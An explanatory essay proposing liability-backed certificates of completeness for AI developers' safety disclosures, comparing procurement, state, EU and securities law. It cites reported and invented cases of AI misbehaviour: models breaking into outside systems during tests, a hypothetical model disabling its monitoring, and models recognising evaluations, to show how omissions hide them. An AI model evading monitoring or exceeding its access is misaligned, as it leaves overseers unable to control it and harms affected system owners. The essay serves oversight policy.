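# Liability-backed certificates of completeness for AI safety disclosures

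## What AI developers disclose about safety, and why omissions are hard to see

A certificate of completeness is a signed statement that the signer has disclosed everything in a defined class of information as of a stated date. US defence contractors have signed such statements about their costs since the 1960s, and they owe the government money when a statement is wrong. AI developers also release a lot of information that other people rely on about how dangerous their models are and how well their safeguards work, but they largely decide what to include. With a liability-backed certificate for AI safety disclosures, a developer would sign a statement that this information is complete and pay if it had left anything out.

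### The documents and their readers

Frontier developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. When they release a model, they usually publish a system card that describes its capabilities, the safety tests they ran and the safeguards they added. An evaluation report describes how someone tested a model for a single capability or behaviour and what they found. The developer's staff write most of these reports, but outside testers write some. In a risk report, a developer argues for an overall judgment about how much danger its models pose. The report may cover models that only the developer's employees use.

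Anthropic published its second risk report in August 2026. It runs to 186 pages, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend), the automation of AI research, and chemical and biological weapons. The misalignment section makes eight numbered claims, including that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that severe unnoticed misalignment is very unlikely. It then lists limitations, one of which is that models may recognise tests as tests more often than Anthropic believes.

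Developers use the findings in these documents to justify releasing a model, to show regulators that they comply with the rules, and to reassure the public, according to *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026). Legislators in California and the European Union have begun to attach duties to some of the documents. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the nonprofit evaluator METR, often talks to people at AI companies who study competitors' system cards and risk reports to learn how they train and monitor their models. Companies get such details mainly from public documents because social and legal barriers make it hard for rivals to share them privately, according to Cotra's *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026).

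### A false statement, a half-truth and a silence

A safety document can mislead its readers in three ways, and an invented developer, Larkfield, can commit all of them.

- **False statement.** Larkfield writes in its system card that its model refused 97% of requests for help with a biological weapon. The test logs show 79%.
- **Misleading half-truth.** The logs do show 97%, but only for single requests. When testers kept pressing for ten messages, the model gave in half the time, and Larkfield mentions only the single requests. The number is right and the impression it leaves is wrong.
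- **Silent omission.** During testing, the model switched off a program that Larkfield had installed to watch it. The card has no section on monitoring and no sentence about the episode.

An outsider has some chance of catching the false 97%. Once the model is public, anyone can write a few hundred similar requests and count the refusals, and a result near 79% would cast doubt on the published figure. The half-truth is harder to catch, but a careful reader can still ask how many messages the testers sent, because the card includes a claim to ask about. The silence about monitoring gives the reader no claim to question. Larkfield's card would look the same if the company had never tested for this behaviour, had tested and found nothing, or had found the episode and left it out. Rerunning tests on the public model would probably not show which of these happened, since the episode may have involved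 an earlier version inside Larkfield's own systems. To find out, an outsider would need the company's records or somebody who works there.

Even the checkable claims can be checked only in part. Vishwarupe and colleagues list what a reader needs to test common kinds of safety claim, and what developers typically leave out. To test a refusal rate on a standard benchmark, the reader needs the prompts, the rules for judging answers, the scoring scheme and the exact version of the model. Developers tend to withhold the prompts and the instructions they gave to raters. To test a claim that outside experts tried and failed to get dangerous help with weapons from the model, the reader needs the experts' protocol and the reasons for the threshold of "dangerous". Developers almost never publish either. Cotra has a more basic complaint, that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too high-level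 and imprecise to verify or disprove cleanly. She also thinks no company's public claims cover all the important questions.

Marked redactions are easier to notice than unmarked omissions, because a reader who sees a blacked-out paragraph knows that something was removed and can ask someone who has seen it. Anthropic (2025) said it removed text from its pilot risk report when publishing it would directly increase the risk of misuse, or would reveal commercially sensitive information without enough public benefit to justify doing so. The company showed all the removed text to METR and to an internal review team, and asked both whether the redactions were appropriate.

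A disclosure can also be incomplete when the developer has looked for incidents and has not decided to hide any. On July 30, 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. It had found them by having an AI agent search roughly 141,000 transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the search missed a set of transcripts, and that staff noticed the gap only in August, while they were assembling material to share with METR. The missing set contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that a first scan flagged, and found no further case as serious. The omission came to light because an outsider was about to see the records.

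*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a personal blog, highlights an eleven-month gap in the classifiers that Anthropic uses to automatically screen for chemical and biological misuse. Anthropic had not noticed the gap earlier, and once it did, it retroactively revised its risk rating for the less novel weapons. Any rule about completeness has to decide how to treat a company that did not know about a problem, and how hard the company should have looked for it.

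### What METR saw that the public did not

Readers of a public document normally cannot tell how an omission affected their judgment, because they never see the fuller version. METR, which tests frontier models, has seen fuller versions of Anthropic's reports and published its reactions.

In February 2026 Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models "very low", and in August it raised the rating to "low". Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the August rating for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They used only the internal version of the report and call their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto publication and to redact any part of the text. It redacted nothing, and METR made only minor changes after Anthropic commented, which did not alter the conclusions.

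METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low. But the reviewers reached that view mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

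The internal version also contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public one. These examples led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public report would therefore have tended to overrate the monitoring, and would have found little in the text to correct the mistake.

The withheld examples did not overturn the overall verdict, and METR might have found the risk low with or without them. But they changed the support for that verdict by showing that the public evidence made monitoring look better than it was. This matters more as models improve. If the risk is low because the models cannot do much harm, that argument weakens with each more capable model, and the case for low risk has to depend more on safeguards such as monitoring.

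This kind of review also has limits. The reviewers compared two documents that Anthropic wrote, so METR would most likely have missed any incident that the company had left out of both.

In November 2026, about two weeks after that review, METR reported on a different part of the same risk report with much better access, including extensive non-public data. It examined how much AI already speeds up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic treats a doubling of the pace of progress as the point where the risk of runaway self-improvement may start to become a concern, and it wrote publicly that the speed-up was significant "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less firm. There, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and thought this more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do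 exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

This is close to a half-truth, though a mild one. The public wording agreed with Anthropic's best estimate, and the company told the public it was less confident than before. But readers did not learn how close the estimate was to the company's early-warning threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed that threshold.

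METR could share its conclusion more freely than the evidence behind it. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic explained that the redacted details were confidential and could help its competitors move faster. That is a serious reason, because a disclosure rule that helped other developers speed up AI research could undermine safety. METR was still free to say that evidence had been redacted, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

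In an earlier review, METR (2026) found a plain misstatement in Anthropic's February report. Anthropic had surveyed staff about how they used its models, and it counted a missing answer to one question as a negative answer. METR considered the survey weak evidence even apart from this error, partly because the sample was so small. Based on Anthropic's evidence alone, the reviewers would probably have rejected its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. They accepted it because of other evidence, including METR's own tests of the model.

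All of these cases come from Anthropic, so it is hard to generalise from them. They came to light because the company writes long risk reports and lets an evaluator read the private versions. Vishwarupe and colleagues make the related point that when the company released Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, outsiders could not reproduce the key safety claims, even under the most cooperative disclosure arrangements anyone could observe. It is harder to tell how much other developers leave out, and the shortage of examples from them is only weak evidence that they leave out less.

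### How much developers disclose

Wan and colleagues' Foundation Model Transparency Index scores AI developers out of 100 by checking what each has made public against a fixed list of indicators. Vishwarupe and colleagues report that the average score in the 2025 edition was 40, lower than the year before. Six major developers, including OpenAI, Google and xAI, scored zero on the section covering basic information about the model. No developer adequately reported train-test overlap, the share of test material that also appeared in the training data, which can inflate test scores.

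In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' policies for identifying and managing catastrophic risks. They adapted their 65 weighted criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and backed each score with quotations.

| Result | Score |
|---|---|
| Highest company (Anthropic) | 34% |
| Median company | 18% |
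| Lowest company (Cohere) | 8% |
| Imaginary company with the best practice of every peer | 54% |

This is partly due to vague wording, according to the paper. Most of the companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" about major steps like pausing development, so an outsider can hardly tell whether a company has kept its word. Seven of the twelve scored zero on involving internal auditors. The scores measure written promises, though, and a company may do more or less than it promises. Some companies have also revised their policies since.

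Neither measurement detects silent omissions. A scorer can mark a company down for saying nothing about an item on the list, such as train-test overlap, but not for leaving out an incident that no outsider has heard of. A developer could in principle earn a perfect transparency score while withholding its worst test result. Readers have to trust that it hasn't, and some say so openly. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz took a favourable view of the August report on the presumption that Anthropic was not silently leaving out the worst of it.

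Better scientific standards would help with part of the problem. Vishwarupe and colleagues want NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, to make authors list every safety claim in a paper along with the evidence a reader would need to check it. Authors would have to weaken any claim if no one is allowed to inspect its evidence, even in confidence. This should make false statements and half-truths riskier to publish. It would do much less about omissions, because authors can list only the claims their paper makes.

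### Borrowing from procurement law

The law addresses omissions through liability, materiality, and certification. Liability is legal responsibility for a wrong, which a court or an agency can turn into an obligation to pay. A fact is material if it is important enough that a reasonable person would weigh it in making the decision. Certifying a statement means formally vouching for it, usually by signing it, so that others may rely on it and hold the signer to it.

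Congress combined the three in the Truth in Negotiations Act of 1962 (TINA), now officially called the Truthful Cost or Pricing Data statute. It wrote the law for a buyer who cannot see the seller's books. When only one company can build an aircraft the Pentagon wants, there are no competing offers to show what a fair price would be, and the contractor holds the facts that would help, such as suppliers' quotes or the hours spent building the last aircraft. TINA requires the contractor to disclose these facts, certify that they are accurate, complete and current, and pay if they were not. Readers of a system card are in a similar position to the Pentagon, except that the Pentagon can calculate how much money an omission cost it.

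## What the law already says about false or incomplete AI safety statements

California can already fine a developer that lies in a system card, and investors can sue the developer if its shares trade on a stock exchange. These laws mostly deal with false statements and half-truths. Few of them cover facts the developer never mentioned, and those that do apply only to particular documents or to answers to particular questions.

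Three examples from Larkfield, an invented company with revenue of $20 billion a year, show the limits of each law. Larkfield reports a refusal rate that is false, reports one based on selected results, and says nothing about the model that switched off monitoring.

### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on January 1, 2026. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed an earlier bill and convened a working group to design a replacement, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025).

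Section 22757.12 of the California Business and Professions Code prohibits frontier developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, must also publish a safety framework for assessing and limiting catastrophic risk, and may not make such a statement about whether they follow it.

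The state does not have to prove that the developer meant to mislead anyone. The section exempts statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances, so an honest but careless statement can still break the law. If Larkfield's managers believed the 97% refusal rate because nobody had opened the test logs, they acted in good faith, but Larkfield would have a hard time arguing that the statement was reasonable. Anthropic's miscounted staff survey is a more realistic test, and nothing suggests bad faith there. A court would have to decide whether the mistake was reasonable and whether it was material, given how little weight METR put on the survey.

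The selective 97% figure is also covered, because a true statement can still mislead. The monitoring episode is harder to cover, since Larkfield made no statement about it. SB 53 has two other provisions that might help.

One is a list of required contents. With each new model, a large developer must publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps it took under its framework. It can publish these in a system card. If Larkfield's framework called for a test of whether the model evades oversight, Larkfield must publish a summary of the result. But every summary leaves things out, and the section sets no standard for which details must be kept. If the episode happened by accident during a test of something else, it may not be part of any of these assessments.

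The other provision requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. Such incidents can include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring. Larkfield's episode would qualify only if the model used deception, the test wasn't designed to provoke that behaviour, and the episode showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. Even then, the report would go to the state, so readers of the system card would learn nothing from it.

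Developers may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe the kind of information they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it, and keep the full text for five years. The section does not require them to send the full text to the state. It also doesn't cover material that was never in the document, so Larkfield, which didn't write a section on monitoring, has no redaction to explain.

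Only California's Attorney General can sue for penalties, which depend on how serious the violation is and are capped at $1 million per violation. Larkfield earns that much in under half an hour. One misleading card might contain several violations, but the total would probably still be too small to matter to a company of this size. The penalty clause covers only large developers, so a smaller frontier developer can break the ban on false statements without facing this fine.

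New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE) takes effect on January 1, 2027. The bill that the legislature passed in June 2025 explicitly barred knowing and materially misleading "omissions." After negotiations with Governor Kathy Hochul, legislators replaced most of the text with language close to California's, which bans materially false or misleading statements. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Developers have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. Illinois has since become the third state to enact a law on frontier developers' transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) argues that California's choices in carrying out SB 53 matter outside the state because other states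 are borrowing from California.

### The European Union

The European Union's AI Act has the clearest rule about incomplete information. Article 91 lets the European Commission require the provider of a general-purpose model to hand over documents and information. Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently supplies "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information" in response. The provider is responsible for the answer even if its lawyers send it.

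The Commission has been able to impose these fines since August 2, 2026. The maximum is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Larkfield that comes to about $600 million, or 600 times California's maximum for one violation.

This rule covers omissions from answers to the Commission's questions. Suppose the Commission tells Larkfield to list every time in the past year that a model disabled or evaded monitoring. If Larkfield leaves out the episode, its answer is incomplete, and it can be fined even if the omission was only negligent. But if the Commission asks only about refusal rates, Larkfield can answer fully without mentioning monitoring. Officials therefore have to ask either very broad questions or the right narrow ones. The public may not see the answers, because the Act requires the Commission to protect confidential business information.

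The negligence standard also affects how thoroughly a company has to search. Anthropic's first search for break-ins by its models missed one of the four incidents. If a regulator had asked for a full list at that point and received only the other three, Anthropic's liability for the incomplete answer would have depended on whether a careful company would have noticed the gap in the search.

Apart from these requests, providers of the most capable models must report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office and keep technical documentation up to date. The same maximum fine applies if they don't. Like California's incident reports, these duties help regulators more than readers.

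### Investors

Anthropic went public on November 19, 2026. It sold 980 million shares at $83 each, for a total of about $81 billion, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). US securities law now gives a very large number of people a reason to read its safety statements closely and a right to sue over some of them.

The main anti-fraud rule is Rule 10b-5, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) issued under the Securities Exchange Act of 1934. Part (b) prohibits untrue statements of material fact in connection with buying or selling securities. It also prohibits omitting a material fact needed to keep what a company did say from being misleading. The rule isn't limited to financial filings, so a misstated refusal rate in a system card could support a claim if investors relied on it. But plaintiffs also have to show that the company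 intended to deceive or, in most courts, was reckless, and that the deception caused their loss.

The Supreme Court decided in *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners* (2024) that this part of the rule does not cover pure omissions. Macquarie owned terminals that stored a high-sulphur fuel oil. A United Nations agency had adopted a limit on sulphur in shipping fuel that threatened demand for that oil, and Macquarie did not discuss the limit in its public filings. When the company later announced that customers were renting less storage, its share price fell about 41%. Moab, an investor, argued that SEC rules had required Macquarie to disclose the threat to demand, and that its silence was therefore fraud.

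The Court unanimously disagreed. Silence can support a claim under Rule 10b-5(b) only if it makes something the company said misleading. Investors can't sue under this provision just because a company left out a fact that SEC rules require, although the SEC can still enforce those rules. Larkfield's selective 97% could therefore be fraud, but the missing section on monitoring could not. If the card had praised the company's monitoring in even one sentence, the episode would have made that sentence a half-truth, so a cautious lawyer might advise Larkfield to say less.

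A registration statement, which a company files with the SEC before it sells shares to the public, carries wider duties. It includes the prospectus that investors receive. Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 makes the company liable if the registration statement contains a material falsehood or half-truth, or omits a material fact "required to be stated therein". SEC rules specify the required facts, which include known trends likely to affect the business and the material factors that make the investment risky. In *Macquarie*, the Court cited Section 11's wording as an example of how Congress creates liability for pure omissions when it wants to.

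Buyers who sue the company under Section 11 do not have to prove intent or carelessness. Directors, the officers who signed and the banks that sold the shares are also liable unless they show that they investigated reasonably. This gives people outside management a reason to search the company's records before the sale.

The section can also apply to opinions, which matters because the main conclusion of a risk report is usually a judgment that the risk is low. In *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015), the Supreme Court held that an honest opinion in a registration statement can still mislead if the company leaves out important facts about how it formed the opinion. The Court's example was a company that says it believes its conduct is lawful without having consulted a lawyer. If Larkfield said it believed its monitoring was effective, that statement could mislead in the same way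 if the company had never tested the monitoring or had seen it fail.

Total damages under Section 11 cannot exceed the price at which the company offered the shares. The ceiling for Anthropic is therefore about $81 billion, although a claim would come near it only if an omission had made the shares almost worthless. A buyer whose shares trade above the offering price has no loss to claim, however serious the omission.

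Section 11 is the part of current law most like TINA's treatment of contractors, because the company is liable for leaving out required facts even if it did so innocently. But the duty protects people who buy shares, so materiality is judged from an investor's point of view, and some dangerous test results may not meet that standard. For example, an investor may care little about a failed safeguard on a model the company uses only internally. Section 11 also applies to the registration statement as of the day it took effect, so it doesn't cover incidents in models Anthropic trains next year.

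Anthropic's annual and quarterly reports will cover some of those later events. The chief executive and chief financial officer have to certify these reports under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, and the SEC can act if a company leaves out required information. In cases of wilful fraud, prosecutors can seek fines of up to $25 million from a company and up to 20 years in prison for individuals. Someone hurt by an AI model who owns no shares cannot sue under any of these provisions.

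### Sales to the government

Developers that sell to federal agencies are also subject to the False Claims Act, which covers anyone who knowingly submits a false claim for government money or knowingly makes a false statement that is material to such a claim. "Knowingly" includes deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard of the truth, so a seller that avoids checking whether its statements are true can still be liable. The Justice Department can sue, and so can private whistleblowers, who receive a share of what the government recovers. A defendant found liable pays three times the government's damages plus a penalty of roughly $14,000 to $29,000 for each false claim. Some of these suits concern defective pricing under the Truth in Negotiations Act (TINA).

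The False Claims Act can cover some omissions. In *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016), a clinic had billed Medicaid for counselling sessions without disclosing that staff lacked the required qualifications. The Supreme Court held that a bill can be a misleading half-truth if it describes specific services but omits that the seller broke a material legal or contractual requirement. The Court called the materiality test demanding. If an agency knows about a violation and keeps paying, that is strong evidence the violation wasn't material.

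The government has used the Act against a company that sold software-driven products with security flaws. In July 2025 Illumina agreed to pay $9.8 million to settle allegations that it had sold gene-sequencing systems to federal agencies without an adequate security programme, and had falsely said the software met cybersecurity standards. Illumina did not admit liability. The Justice Department contended that the claims were false whether or not anyone had exploited the flaws.

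A similar case against Larkfield would need to connect the safety information to the payment. If an agency's contract required an accurate report of all known monitoring failures, and Larkfield billed the agency while hiding the episode, the government would have a plausible claim. If the contract didn't cover safety testing, the government probably wouldn't have a claim over an omission from the public system card. An agency can therefore create a duty of completeness by writing one into its contracts, without new legislation.

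### What Congress might add

No federal statute specifically governs what frontier developers say about safety. Three serious proposals were before Congress in early December 2026, but none had become law. According to Hashim, Irwin and Ford's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), all three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

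The FRONTIER Act has the longest history of the three. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that its sponsors introduced it on July 23, 2026, and that the House referred it to two committees. Representative Lori Trahan has since revised it, but Jay Obernolte, the Republican who led the original with her, has not formally joined the new version.

The July text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would prohibit a developer from "knowingly" making an inaccurate statement in its transparency report, or conveying a false impression, on any subject the report has to cover. The false-impression wording clearly covers half-truths. But the ban is narrower than California's, because it applies only to that report and the government would have to prove knowledge. The bill also repeats California's exception for good-faith and reasonable statements, but the exception would have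 little effect here, since a developer that knows a statement is inaccurate can hardly have made it in good faith.

The bill is tougher than SB 53 in other ways. A developer that redacts a document would have to send the full version to the new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, as in SB 53, but each day counts as a separate violation. If a court treated a false report as a continuing violation for as long as it stayed online, the penalty for a year could reach $365 million. The US Attorney General could sue, and so could state attorneys general who had opted in.

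The bill's reporting rules also improved between drafts. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* noted that an earlier draft, unlike the state laws, did not count a model's use of deception to evade its developer's controls as a critical safety incident. The July bill counts it as one and gives developers 72 hours to report such an incident.

It also contains something very close to a certificate of completeness, though the developer doesn't sign it. A "very large" developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would have to hire a licensed verification organisation to report at least every six months on whether the developer manages catastrophic risk adequately. The verifier's responsible official would certify that the report is accurate and "does not omit any material information".

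This certificate can only be as complete as the verifier's knowledge. The developer has to provide records, staff and systems on request, and the verifier has to describe any material limits on its access. But the July text doesn't require the developer to sign a matching statement that it has volunteered everything relevant. If the verifier never learns about Larkfield's monitoring episode and has no reason to ask, the verifier's official can honestly sign a report that omits the episode.

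The SAFE AI Act and the MONITOR Act would rely more on government access and approval. Three House members, one of them a Republican, released a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act on December 2, Targeted News Service reported. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies use or release them. In their November announcement, the sponsors promised incident reporting, more transparency and civil penalties, but did not specify what happens if a report is incomplete (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act a day after the draft, according to Targeted News Service. It would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model and use independent verifiers, as the FRONTIER Act does.

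An evaluator working inside Larkfield might find the monitoring episode without anyone admitting to it, which is an advantage over rules about statements. But this helps only if the evaluator can read old test logs as well as run new tests, and most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would not start for 18 months.

Anthropic's 2025 legislative proposal, the *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework*, would require developers to certify that they comply with their safety frameworks and to name a corporate officer responsible for compliance. It would ban "intentionally false or materially misleading statements" about compliance, and Anthropic later wrote that lying about it should be an explicit violation of law. Developers would also have to identify and justify any "redactions or omissions" from the required information. SB 53, the law California enacted, requires this only for redactions.

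But its enforcement would be weaker. An attorney general could seek civil penalties for material violations, but developers would have 30 days to fix a violation. If correcting the document were enough, a developer could publish a misleading system card and fix it only if someone noticed, without paying a penalty. The certificate would also cover compliance with a framework the developer wrote, not the completeness of what it told the public.

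In October 2026 Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating among lawmakers. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) called the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it could make the release of a dangerous model harder to stop than it is today.

### Where a duty of completeness exists

The table covers the laws above, together with the two proposals that have specific wording on false or missing information.

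| Law or proposal | Duty of completeness | State of mind | Who can enforce it | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Only for required contents and critical incidents | No intent needed; good-faith, reasonable statements exempt | State Attorney General | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act (New York, from January 2027) | Close to California's | Close to California's | State attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million |
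| EU AI Act | Yes, in answers to Commission requests | Intent or negligence | European Commission | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Rule 10b-5(b) | None; half-truths only | Intent or, in most courts, recklessness | Investors, SEC, prosecutors | Investors' losses; criminal fine of $25 million for a company |
| Section 11 | Yes, for facts required in a registration statement | None for the company | Investors | Total offering price (about $81 billion for Anthropic) |
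| False Claims Act | None in general; half-truths in claims for payment | Knowledge, deliberate ignorance or reckless disregard | Justice Department, whistleblowers | Triple damages plus about $29,000 per claim |
| FRONTIER Act (July 2026 text) | Required contents and critical incidents for developers; verifiers certify no material omissions | Knowledge, for developers' false statements | US Attorney General, opted-in state attorneys general | $1 million per violation per day |
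| Anthropic's 2025 proposal | Must flag and justify omissions from required information | Intent, for false statements | Attorney general | Civil penalties, amount not set |

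## What a contractor certifies, and which information it covers

Congress passed TINA in 1962 because it recognised how easily a contractor could overcharge the government when nobody else was bidding, according to *Contract Pricing* (1992), a report by GAO, which audits federal spending for Congress.

The report includes one contractor that auditors caught decades later. The company had a lower quote for a part from another qualified supplier but left the higher price in its proposal. It charged for buying parts that it already had in stock at a lower cost. It also won a price cut from a subcontractor before the negotiation ended and didn't tell the government. The government could not have learned any of this from the proposal alone. The auditors put the overpricing at more than $3 million.

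### One contract, from proposal to signature

Ostrander, an invented company, is the only maker of a gearbox for an Army helicopter. The Army wants 400 gearboxes, and Ostrander plans to ask for $150,000 each, or $60 million in all.

Title 10 of the United States Code requires Ostrander to submit cost or pricing data because the Army expects only one bid, will negotiate the price, and expects to pay more than a set threshold. That threshold is $10 million for contracts signed after June 30, 2026, according to Inside Government Contracts' *The $10 Million TINA Threshold Is Now in Effect* (2026).

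An official may not demand certified data when one of the exceptions in the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Prohibition on obtaining certified cost or pricing data* (2026) applies. The regulation (the FAR) is the rulebook for federal purchasing. If a second company could make the gearbox and both made independent offers, the Army would normally rely on competition to keep the price fair. Ostrander would also be exempt if a law set the price, or if the gearbox were a commercial product (roughly, a type that companies sell to ordinary customers). In exceptional cases, the head of the Army's contracting office can waive the requirement in writing, for example if Ostrander supplied certified data for an earlier batch and the Army needs only an update.

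The law firm Haynes Boone reports that Congress directed the Pentagon, in the defence act for 2026, to exempt "nontraditional" defence contractors, a category that includes all small businesses.

An AI developer that sold its standard model to the Pentagon would probably not have to certify its costs, because the model would count as a commercial product. This makes sense for prices, since the buyer can instead use rival offers and sales to other customers to judge whether a price is fair. But a buyer learns much less about safety from competition. Three developers can compete for the same customer while each leaves out its worst test result. A certificate for safety disclosures should therefore not copy TINA's exceptions for competition and commercial products.

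Ostrander is an old defence contractor with no exception to claim, so it fills in a standard proposal format. The current version is in the *FAR Overhaul*, a rewrite of the Federal Acquisition Regulation that DoD's *Class Deviation* (2026) has required Pentagon officials to use since March 16, 2026. Ostrander breaks its price down into materials, labour, indirect costs such as rent, and other costs. For each material it gives the source, quantity and price. It explains how it made its estimates, including any judgments and any allowance for things going wrong. It attaches an index of all the certified data it has enclosed or identified, and adds to the index when new data come in. Submitting the proposal gives the Army the right to examine the records behind it before awarding the contract.

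After the two sides bargain and agree on $56 million, someone at Ostrander signs the certificate. The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Certificate of Current Cost or Pricing Data* (2026) gives the wording at section 15.406-2, and the rewritten version changes little except the section numbers. The signer certifies that "to the best of my knowledge and belief" the data submitted in support of the proposal "are accurate, complete, and current as of" a stated date, normally the day the two sides agreed on the price. The certificate also covers the data behind any rates that the company and the government had agreed on in advance. The form ends with lines for the firm, signature, name, title, and date of signing.

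The form doesn't require the signer to hold a particular rank. A chief executive must personally certify a listed company's annual report, but Ostrander's contracts manager could sign this certificate. That manager may not know what the purchasing department heard from a supplier last week. Under the regulation, the company is still responsible if it had information reasonably available that showed the data were wrong or incomplete, even if its negotiators didn't know. The words "knowledge and belief" may help the manager against an accusation of lying, but they don't excuse the company from repaying the money.

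Refusing to sign would not help Ostrander either, because the duty to repay comes from the law and the contract. The law firm Sheppard Mullin explains in the National Law Review that a contractor cannot use the lack of a certificate as a defense. The signature gives a named person a reason to ask colleagues what is missing, and it gives prosecutors a specific statement to use if the company knew the data were incomplete.

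Some of the relevant facts belong to other companies. Ostrander buys bearings for the gearboxes from Pell, another invented company, for $14 million. Because Ostrander has to submit certified data and Pell's price is above the threshold, Pell must certify its own data to Ostrander. The same rule applies to suppliers further down the chain, as long as every company above them had to submit data and their own price is above the threshold. Pell's price is also more than a tenth of Ostrander's, so Ostrander normally has to give the Army Pell's data, along with its own analysis of whether Pell's price is reasonable. If defective data from Pell raised the price significantly, the Army can reduce what it pays Ostrander.

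Including suppliers makes sense. GAO studied audits from 1987 to 1990 that had found defective pricing by main contractors, and estimated that about four in five involved overstated subcontract prices. The sample was small, so the true share could have been from 62% to 96%. GAO counted purchases from any supplier as subcontracts, and the Pentagon objected to this.

AI developers also get important safety information from others, such as companies they hire to attack their models to find weaknesses. If a certificate covered only tests by the developer's own staff, the developer could hire others to look for the worst problems and leave out what they found.

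### Facts and judgments

A contractor can certify that its data are complete only if it knows which data count. Title 10 defines cost or pricing data as all facts that, on the date of the price agreement, "a prudent buyer or seller would reasonably expect to affect price negotiations significantly". The definition excludes judgments but includes the facts on which they are based.

The test depends on what a prudent person would expect, so Ostrander cannot leave out a fact just because its staff thought it unimportant. The facts also go well beyond accounting records. The *Chapter Introduction* from the Defense Acquisition University, which trains Pentagon buyers, lists supplier quotes, changes in production methods, and management decisions that could significantly affect costs.

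Suppose Ostrander estimates 95 hours of labour per gearbox in its proposal. Its time sheets show an average of 82 hours for the last 60 gearboxes, and last month its managers approved the purchase of a faster cutting machine. The time sheets and the decision to buy the machine are facts. The 95-hour estimate is a judgment, as is any prediction of how many hours the machine will save. Ostrander may still propose 95 hours, perhaps because it has to train new workers, but it must disclose the 82-hour average and the decision to buy the machine so that the Army can argue for a lower figure.

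The contractor therefore doesn't certify that the estimate will turn out right or that the price is fair. Under the regulation, having a certificate is no substitute for analysing the proposal. TINA is meant to give both sides the same facts, but they can still disagree about what those facts mean.

Most disputes about the line between fact and judgment go to the Armed Services Board of Contract Appeals, a tribunal for disputes between the Pentagon and its contractors. In *Litton Systems* (1992), the Board described factual information as "discrete and quantifiable" and said that, unlike estimates and judgments, it can be verified and audited. The distinction works well for time sheets and invoices, but it is harder to apply when a company distrusts a fact it has or when a document mixes facts with estimates.

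In *Cutler-Hammer v. United States* (1969), a contractor based its price on a quote from the only subcontractor that had ever made the product. It did not disclose a lower quote from a supplier that would have needed a lot of technical help. According to the National Law Review article, the court sent the case back to determine how much extra the government would have allowed for the less reliable supplier, so the contractor's doubts could reduce what it owed. But a company that distrusts a fact should still disclose it and explain its doubts, and this rule is also useful for AI developers that distrust an alarming test result.

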